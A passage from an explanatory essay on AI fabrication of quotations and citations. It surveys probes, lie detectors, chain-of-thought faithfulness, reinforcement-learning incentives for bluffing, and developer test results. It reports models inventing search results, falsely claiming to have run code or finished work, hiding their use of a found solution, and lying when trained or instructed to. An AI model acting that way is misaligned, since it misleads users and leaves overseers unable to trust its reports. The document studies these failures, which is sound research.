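If requests for quotations work the same way, the student's question was risky, because the historian's name is familiar but the model may never have memorised the sentence she wants. Recognising the name could switch off the warning that would have made the model decline. This would support the view that the quotation was an error, because the warning was not active when the model wrote it. However, Anthropic's published examples involve names rather than quotations. They come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by current standards, and the method captures only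 a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

Another of Anthropic's examples looks more like indifference to the truth. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model. They describe this as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, though a calculation could have taken place in the part of the network that their method misses. Claude's claim resembles that of a chatbot that says it has quoted from a file it could not read.

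### Signals inside invented references

Researchers can also look for the information directly with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generate thousands of computer-science references and checked each reference field by field against a database and the web. They then fed the references back into the model and trained a separate probe for each field to tell correct entries from wrong ones.

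On topics left out of their training, the probes had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92. But a probe trained on one citation field, such as the title, was close to chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59). The model's activations contain information about whether a title is wrong and whether an author list is wrong, but apparently no common signal that a reference is made up.

Chen and colleagues also found a small set of neurons that affect these errors. Amplifying them produced more hallucinations, and suppressing them improved accuracy. Although these neurons help cause the errors, their activity does not necessarily indicate that the output is wrong.

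*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined the activations of Tülu-3-8B, a small open model, in the exact context in which it had written each of 2,363 fabricated and 2,224 real citations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements distinguished those very well (AUC 0.947) but scored 0.434 on the citations, no better than probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. A second probe, trained on citations from half of the data, reached 0.886 on citations from different questions. A measure of question difficulty barely predicted which citations were fabricated, so the second probe was not just detecting hard questions.

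Naboulsi declines to conclude that the model knows a citation is fake. The probe may be detecting familiarity instead. A network could process a memorised title differently from one it is composing, without anything in it representing the new title as false. The failure of the general truth probe fits that explanation but does not prove it, because probes often fail on material unlike what they were trained on.

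### What a chain of thought can show

The most direct evidence that a model knows it is inventing something is a chain of thought that states a plan to make something up, followed by an answer that presents the invention as genuine. The 64 cases from the AI Village fit this description, as does the reported case of o3 inventing an answer to a puzzle. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an early version of the model fabricated a report of search results that it knew the user could not verify. In the repeated test with the scanned magazine article, however, the reasoning mentioned the unreadable file but contained no plan to invent a quotation.

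A stated plan matters more if the written reasoning affects the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by planting text in models' reasoning. One planted passage told the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because he was human and the model hated humans. A milder version's reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the planted text influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose this. A written plan to invent a quotation may therefore affect the answer, and a later denial by the model would be weak evidence that it didn't.

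The absence of a plan in a model's reasoning proves much less. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests of whether reasoning models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them as little as 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave another model Gemma 27B's reasoning about whether to be honest or to deceive, with any statement of the decision removed. The other model correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest decisions but only about 53 percent of the deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Reasoning that led to deception often gave no clear sign of it, even when it ran to nearly 1,000 words.

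Most users have even less evidence, because they see only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the sentence that shows whether the model knew the quotation was invented. The summary may also describe the reasoning in words the model never used, so "fabricating a quotation" could be the summariser's description of a draft that the model had not yet decided to present as real.

Models' own explanations are even weaker evidence. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside the network, one pathway had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Claude had apparently learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations, separately from learning to do it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from a made-up account. The researchers instead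 inserted known concepts into models' activations and found that the models could sometimes notice and identify them. Some self-reports may therefore be informative, but a user who asks "Did you make that up?" cannot tell which ones.

A model's ability to spot its own mistake later can also be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) showed models their earlier reasoning in a separate session and asked them to identify clearly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such an error, which the researchers took as a sign that strong models are aware of making them. But it also flagged steps in 40 of the other 56 questions. A model that flags this many questions will catch nearly every real error, so the result is weak evidence of what the model knew while it was reasoning.

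A model may not stop at once even when it detects that it should. Anthropic studied a trick that got Claude to begin giving bomb-making instructions, and found that pressure to keep the text grammatical and consistent led Claude to finish its sentence before refusing. This could happen even when Claude had detected that it should refuse. A model that has written the historian's name and an opening quotation mark might be under similar pressure to continue, though nobody has traced such a case.

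### Lie detectors in twelve settings

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which the model believes the opposite of what it writes. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, identified possible lies much as the MASK test does, by checking whether a model under pressure contradicted the answers it gave when asked neutrally. In one example, the model was acting as spokesman for a celebrity family. The study covered 12 settings, including flattery, deliberate underperformance and false explanations of how the model had reached an answer. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

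The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On the kinds of lies used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. The trained models seemed to have learned what lies looked like in particular settings. For instance, training on one false claim of inability helped them detect another, but training on factual lies did not help them detect lies in role-play.

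Without special training, Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, while the much larger Qwen3-235B did almost perfectly (0.98 to 0.99). Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. This suggests that much of their success comes from reading the transcript rather than introspection. Reading the transcript would help little with a quotation from an obscure book, because the transcript may contain no sign that anything is wrong.

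Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some models have no access to the cause of their own answers. One model learned from examples that a star marked the correct option. It then chose a wrong option because it was starred, and gave a plausible reason that never mentioned the star. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is not hiding anything. The same could be true of a chatbot that explains where it found a quotation it actually invented.

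### Models trained or instructed to lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to lie. A trained model might come to believe the false statement or produce it as a reflex, so the UK AI Security Institute team built 13 reasoning models whose chains of thought showed a hidden belief. One believed its user was female and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

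They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Detector | Median when instructed to lie | Median when trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Its answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

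A separate model that read the chain of thought did better on the models trained to lie, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief, which favoured that detector. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They also found a calibration discrepancy in the code for an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96 percent of lies with 1 percent false alarms. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

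Lie detectors had already done similarly poorly on *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of lies that models were instructed or trained to tell. According to Cooney and colleagues, both kinds tested, probes and classifiers that use follow-up questions, performed near chance in many settings.

EleutherAI, a research group that competed against 18 other teams in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, did much better. Its detector had a small model answer the question itself, split the suspect answer into separate claims and judge each one. This reached an average AUC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised it only to 0.945. Each of the five simple probes it tested ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. But the small model had instructions to label an answer deceptive if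 it confidently stated even one false claim, so it would treat an honest mistake as a lie. It can also catch only the mistakes that its own knowledge lets it recognize.

### Censored models

Open models from Chinese developers provide naturally occurring examples. Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, so they evidently had at least some of the facts. After training on general honesty that did not mention these subjects, the smaller model stated 73 percent of the relevant facts over ten attempts, up from 26 percent.

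When the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged whether the answer was false almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored in this way. Asking it to confess to inaccuracies worked less well. The larger model gave more false alarms, and the smaller one confessed more often to truthful answers than to untruthful ones. The models had the information and could report it when asked the right question, but it was missing from their original answers. It remains uncertain whether they were using it when they wrote those answers.

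Unlike a model that censors what it knows about Tiananmen Square, a model that never memorised the historian's book has no true answer to withhold when it invents a quotation. It could know only that it doesn't remember the passage. Detectors that look for a conflict between a statement and a belief may therefore find nothing, even if the model has good evidence that it is guessing.

### Detectors tried on fabricated citations

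Researchers have tested detectors on fabricated citations, but these detectors don't measure lying. The author test and the probes trained on references detect invented references, whether or not the model represents them as invented. Looking references up catches fabrications more reliably, and tools such as CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026) describe in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, check them field by field. However, a lookup provides no information about the model's state when it wrote the references.

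Cooney and colleagues came closest to testing for lies about citations. Among other behaviours, they trained models to invent academic references in answers about AI safety. But they tested the detectors on the models' replies when asked whether they deliberately fabricated citations, not on the references themselves. They also combined the results with those for three other behaviours and gave no separate accuracy for citations.

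No published study seems to have tested a lie detector on invented quotations as a model writes them. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish sentences that a model openly makes up in a historian's style from genuine sentences that it copies from a page. The genuine sentences would have to be unfamiliar to the model, or the probe might only detect memorised text. If the probe then classed the model's false quotations with its open inventions, that would be evidence that the model represented them as invented. Changing the signal that the probe detects, and checking whether the model still supplied the quotation, would help to show whether the model used this information.

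## Whether reinforcement learning makes fabrication more common

If invented quotations score better on average than honest alternatives, training could make a model invent them more often, whether or not it represents them as false. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation on small models, though mostly with mathematics, logic and code.

### When inventing a quotation pays

Suppose that during training a user asks for a quotation from a file the model can't read. If the model admits this, the grader gives it 0.2, because the answer is honest but not much help. If it invents a quotation, it earns 1 when the grader accepts the quotation and −1 when the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share q of inventions, the average reward for inventing is:

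(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

This is higher than 0.2 whenever q is below 0.4, so inventing pays if the grader catches fewer than 40 percent of inventions.

The model doesn't need to do this calculation, because training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose four of eight answers admit the problem, four contain inventions, and the grader catches one of the inventions. The average reward is 0.35. The three undetected inventions score well above that and the admissions score 0.15 below it, so training makes admissions less likely even though each earned a positive reward. If the grader caught two inventions, the average would be 0.1, and training would make admissions more likely because they would score above it.

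The 40 percent limit depends on the rewards. If a caught invention scored 0 instead of −1, inventing would score higher on average than admitting until the grader caught 80 percent of inventions. If a caught invention still scored −1 but an admission scored 0.6, the limit would fall to 20 percent.

Even when the model can read the file, inventing a sentence can earn more reward than searching for one. If the search finds a suitable sentence 60 percent of the time and the model otherwise admits failure, its average reward is 0.68. Inventing a sentence without searching would earn more on average if the grader caught fewer than 16 percent of inventions.

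### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing hallucinations. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher on average when the search finds nothing useful.

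They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence p then scores on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering gains points on average only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75, and 9 points when it is 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the threshold is 0.75 and loses 1 point when it is 0.9.

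The calculation identifies the best strategy under a given scoring rule, but a model may not learn that strategy. Developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, but benchmark scores are not the same as training rewards. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two rules to compare the results.

Transluce suggested two further explanations for o3's claims about its actions. First, training may have rewarded only correct final answers, in which case o3 would have earned no reward for saying that it was stuck or for accurately describing how it reached an answer. Second, o3 had no access to its earlier reasoning in later turns, and training may have discouraged it from saying so when a tester asked for an explanation.

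The missing reasoning could explain why o3 gave false explanations when questioned, but not why it first claimed to have run code. The reasoning was also missing because of how OpenAI built the system, not because of RL. Transluce tested a model that OpenAI had already trained, so it could not check either explanation by changing the training.

### PersonQA and the o3 comparison

The figures people most often cite against RL come from the system card that OpenAI (2025) published for o3 and o4-mini in April. The card compares both models with the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers on many subjects.

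| Model | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA was twice o1's, but it also got more questions right. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, as the figures suggest, o1 left 37 percent of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8 percent. In every hundred questions, o3 therefore answered 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong.

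We would expect this if o3 was more likely than o1 to guess. o3 would beat o1 by 59 points to 47 if wrong answers carried no penalty, but o1 would win by 31 to 26 if each wrong answer lost a point.

The comparison doesn't show that RL caused the change, because OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale RL, including o1, which hallucinated least. The models also differ in other ways, including size. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world, and wrote that more research was needed to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

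Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. Reasoning models did better in other comparisons. In OpenAI's later figures for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking made about a third as many errors per claim as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

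### Reasoning models and the models they came from

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on simple factual questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found higher hallucination rates for reasoning models, although they abstained more often when asked directly whether something existed. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025), eight reasoning models that can interpret images did worse on all five tests than the models they were built from.

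The reasoning text does not seem to be the main cause of fabrication. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8 percent both with reasoning off and at the highest setting tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly, from 7.2 to 8.1 percent, mostly because of questions about cause and effect. But switching off a model's reasoning does not undo its training, so these tests cannot measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

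Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sorted reasoning models by how developers had trained them. Some had gone through supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning and then RL, and others through only one of the two. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with that of a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions. These are some of their results:

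| Training for reasoning | Reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
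| Fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models trained in both stages, fine-tuning and RL, improved on both tests. The models trained with only RL mostly got worse, but so did those trained with only fine-tuning, which shows that accuracy can fall without RL. A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the effect of using both stages as still disputed.

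The three RL-only comparisons are the most informative about RL because they compare each model with the one its training started from. The other comparisons isolate the effect of RL less well. Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with its reasoning on and off, so both versions had been through RL. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with a related chat model because the base model was too expensive to run.

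They also scored only accuracy, so an invented answer and an "I don't know" counted the same. Some of the losses may have had little to do with guessing, because the RL-only models often got stuck repeating the same reasoning or gave a final answer that did not match that reasoning.

### Training the same model with and without unanswerable questions

The best evidence that RL can make models less willing to abstain comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used RL to train each of four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Before and after training, they tested the models on questions with no answer, including mathematics problems that lacked essential information. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

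All four models abstained less after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30 percent of one set of unanswerable word problems before RL and 8 percent after. One example problem gives the average of a list of consecutive integers with one number erased, but not where the list began. The model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 79 percent, compared with none after standard RL. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, abstained on only 4 percent, and didn't learn to abstain reliably until 30 percent of the training problems were unanswerable.

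RL on problems that always have an answer caused these models to abstain less, and RL that sometimes rewarded abstention caused most of them to abstain much more. The second kind of training usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent on primary-school problems and from 57 to 50 percent on a harder set.

The evidence is weaker for Shi and colleagues' further conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge beyond mathematics. They base it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstaining on 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical or scientific problems, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to any ordinary factual question would have done equally well.

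### Changing only the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the effect of rewards more directly by starting several training runs from the same model and changing only the rewards the grader gave.

In one task, the model had to decide whether a short Python function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it also had to supply an input on which the function failed, and a program checked that input. If it answered "correct", it received a fixed reward without any check, even when the function was buggy.

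Reinforcement learning should keep a model honest if the share of its attempts that succeed before training, multiplied by the reward for a valid failing input, is greater than the reward for the unchecked answer. One of the code models succeeded in 73.5 percent of its attempts. If success earned 1, training should keep that model honest when the unchecked answer earned 0.5, but teach it to bluff when the unchecked answer earned 0.9.

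Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, using code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In the logic puzzles, the model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed from some rules. They counted honesty as collapsed if at most 20 percent of answers were honest at the end of a run. This never happened when p × r was greater than b. On the easier logic puzzles, honesty collapsed in every run when p × r was 0.80 times b, but in none of the four runs when it was 0.95 times b.

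The runs at 0.95 survived because the model got better at the honest task during training. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Below the threshold, five of the nine runs with a real check survived, but none of the nine lottery runs did. A grader that checks sources may therefore train the model to find real sources as well as catch invented ones.

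Training could also make the model call buggy functions "correct" more often at first, because that was the right answer for half of the functions and the model was rewarded for giving it. In one run where the rewards favoured honesty, the model recognised only 26 percent of buggy functions after ten steps. When the researchers trained it on buggy functions alone, it recognised 92 percent. Rewarding confident, genuine quotations might similarly make a model more likely to supply a quotation when it has none, though this is only an analogy.

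In ten models that had collapsed on the easier logic puzzles, a probe fitted before RL still separated true conclusions from false ones, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. The models had kept information that no longer appeared in their answers, which the researchers call bluffing. However, the probe's original cutoff now labeled most of the false conclusions as true. The result also doesn't show that the models used the retained information when they gave false answers.

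The mathematics condition also tested a penalty for wrong answers. A small model that got 70.1 percent of its attempted problems right earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer. The published ratios imply that it kept answering when the penalty was about 3 points but learned to abstain on nearly every question when it was about 9. These match Kalai and colleagues' penalties for confidence thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. At the higher penalty, a model that could judge its confidence well would still have answered the questions it was at least 90 percent sure of.

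These experiments isolate the effect of the reward better than any comparison of finished models, but they used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many conditions had only one run. Bottman and Oblomkov say they have not tested the threshold on larger models or open-ended tasks. They also cite *Audit where hacks pay* (2026), which used a similar calculation to predict whether occasional stricter checks would stop models from exploiting a weak grader. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs.

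### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Human graders can also reward false evidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. The grader was a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments in some runs, and on the general preferences of chatbot users in others. The researchers also trained a coding model, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

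They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes for each program. After RL, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted its answers more often:

| Task and grader | Wrong answers accepted before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, grader trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
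| Stories, grader trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model Wen and colleagues studied made up evidence before and after RL, but the fabricated evidence became more persuasive. Before training, some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example after training, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented passages, marked as quotations and full of precise economic figures. The person judging the answer cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The study didn't count these fabrications, so it doesn't show that they became more common. *Machine Bullshit* did find more false claims after training for user satisfaction, but those claims were about product features.

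Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story experiments. The software had cut the stories so short that, in about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model did not have enough information to find the right answer. The grader did not see the stories, so it could not penalise a fake quotation, even though it could reward an argument for sounding good.

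They repeated one of the three experiments and gave both the model and the grader the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it stayed near 50 percent. They had also switched to a newer model. When they shortened the stories again with the new model, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the grader's scores rose. Access to the full stories therefore made a large difference, but it does not explain all of the change from the original results. They did not repeat the tests with human judges.

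The criticism weakens Wen and colleagues' claim about standard training, in which developers normally let the model and the grader see the relevant text. It also makes the experiment more like the unreadable PDF case, because the model had to argue from a text it mostly could not see and the grader could not check what it wrote.

### Fabrication before reasoning models, and RL that reduces it

RL on reasoning tasks cannot have created the problem. GPT-3.5 fabricated most of its citations in Walters and Wilder's test before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and Kalai and colleagues' statistical argument applies to models trained without RL. Reasoning models also don't always fabricate more than other models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did fairly well in the audit of biomedical references.

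Some kinds of RL reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human or AI feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) rewarded a model that interprets aerial and satellite images for correcting its hallucinations. The share of final answers with hallucinations fell from about 85–90 percent to less than 10 percent. But the share of first attempts with hallucinations fell only from about 90 percent to 80 percent, so the model had mainly learned to correct hallucinations rather than avoid them. If the detector that supplied the reward also measured the results, some of the improvement may only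 reflect the model learning to produce answers that the detector didn't flag.

### From mathematics to quotations

These experiments show that RL can make a small model abstain less or bluff more, and that a different reward can have the opposite effect. They were not tests of ChatGPT or Claude, where the effect of RL depends on how often graders checked sources and how they scored answers that admitted failure. Developers rarely publish such details. A developer might also train a model to be honest about missing files while rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and the two could have opposite effects on fabrication.

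None of the experiments measured how often a model invents quotations. A researcher could measure this by asking the versions of Olmo 3 from just before and just after RL for sentences from obscure books and unreadable files. Testing the proposed mechanism as well would require training two copies of the earlier version on such requests, one with a grader that can see the sources and one with a grader that cannot. If fabrication rose only with the second grader, the cause would be the failure to check sources, not RL in general.

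## What would show that fabrication is being reduced

When Boaz Barak offered to pass the scanned-PDF problem on to colleagues at OpenAI, the critic objected that the company might fix that one case and so hide a general tendency to make things up. Suppose a model invents quotations 20 percent of the time for each of ten equally common kinds of request, one of which involves scanned PDFs. If the developer fixes the problem only for scans, the overall rate falls to 18 percent, but a test that used only scans would suggest that the problem was gone.

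OpenAI and Anthropic have both published evidence that their newer models mislead users less. This improvement would meet the critic's objection only if it extended to kinds of request that the developers did not set out to fix.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, Astra made fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. According to OpenAI, the improvement was largest at settings that gave the models little time to reason.

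OpenAI also gave both models coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports. It counted false claims about completed actions, access to tools, checks performed, and work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made such claims at four times Astra's rate.

A simpler test is closer to the critic's unreadable PDF. OpenAI set a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final answers that didn't acknowledge this. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. That is a large improvement, but we can't tell from the ratio alone how common the failure is, since the rates could have been 50 and 5 percent, or 1 and 0.1 percent.

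OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products give the model to discourage this kind of deception, so people using ChatGPT may see lower rates than the tests found.

### Anthropic's mixed results

Anthropic trains Claude to decline when it isn't confident of an answer, and not to invent facts or sources. The results have not improved steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5, and three earlier Claude models its prompts that asked for an unavailable tool or referred to something missing. These are the shares of prompts on which each model hallucinated:

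| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing attachment or other context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

Mythos 5 was the newest and most capable of the four models, yet it hallucinated more than twice as often as Opus 4.8 in the tests with unavailable tools and twice as often in those with missing context. Anthropic says this is because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer. That helped on factual questions, since the model often knew the answer, but it had no way to know the answer when the attachment was missing.

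The factual tests show the same trade-off. Mythos 5 had a higher net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) than Opus 4.8 on all four of Anthropic's tests without web search. But Opus 4.8 declined to answer more often, and it gave the smallest share of wrong answers on three of the tests. The student looking for a quotation she can safely print might therefore be better off with Opus 4.8, though a user who wants as many correct answers as possible would prefer Mythos 5.

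Opus 4.8 also did best at rejecting false assumptions, with Mythos 5 second. Anthropic asked about each nonexistent thing twice, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once in a way that assumed it existed ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passed only if it rejected the premise both times. The test is relevant to quotations because someone who asks for a historian's sentence about pubs assumes that she wrote one.

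Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, improved in some ways and got worse in others. Anthropic had other Claude models conduct about 4,100 simulated investigations of its behaviour. Fable 5.1 misrepresented the contents of files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous models, which is encouraging for cases like the critic's. It also claimed less often to have finished work that it had not.

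However, on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Fable 5.1 was less honest than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When the operator's instructions called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its chain of thought, the model recognised that these claims were false but treated them as low-harm. Because the model knew the claims were false, these answers meet one condition for lying more clearly than any invented quotation discussed so far, although the model was following the operator's instructions.

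In another test, Anthropic left the solution to a coding task where the model could find it. In 70.1 percent of cases, Fable 5.1 used the solution without telling the user. Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, did so more often. Copying without credit misleads the user about how the model reached its answer, though it is not fabrication.

Anthropic reported that the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the 5.2 models, released on 9 November, communicated more clearly than earlier ones. Clearer writing could make a false report easier to spot or more persuasive.

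*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for the 5.2 models on an exercise in which biologists worked with the model. The model was very good at supporting literature reviews, but sometimes cited "literature with only shallow contextual relevance". If models stop inventing papers and start citing real ones that hardly bear on the point, the citations will pass a database lookup, and someone would have to read the papers to notice the problem.

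### Rewarding doubt and confession

Training on some unanswerable problems can make a small model far more willing to say "I don't know", as Shi, Zhao and Song found. Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for stating that confidence accurately. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward is:

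c − (q − c)²

Suppose the model has only partly memorized a sentence, and such sentences turn out to be genuine 20 percent of the time. If it gives the sentence 90 percent confidence, it scores 0.99 when the sentence is genuine and −0.81 when it isn't, an average of −0.45. If it gives 20 percent confidence, it scores 0.36 or −0.04, an average of 0.04. For any true chance p that the sentence is genuine, the model's average score is highest, at p², when its stated confidence is exactly p.

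Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models with this rule in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The models' stated confidence became much more accurate, and they gave no fewer right answers. Ordinary RL made stated confidence less accurate.

This reward might not stop a model from supplying doubtful quotations. If declining scores 0, a guess labelled with 20 percent confidence still scores slightly more. The student would get a quotation marked as probably wrong, which is much better than one presented as genuine, though she might paste it into her essay without the warning. The method also needs a grader that can tell whether the quotation is real.

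In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen, Barak and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer, a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so a model that has cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

When the model had lied or left something out of its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest. According to OpenAI, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That percentage depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it confesses. If it misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22 percent of its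 misbehaviour.

Confessions leave the invented quotation in the answer, but they help if the product shows them to the user or uses them to reject the answer and try again. The model also needs some information that the quotation is invented, so confessions won't catch a sentence it misremembers with no sign of the error.

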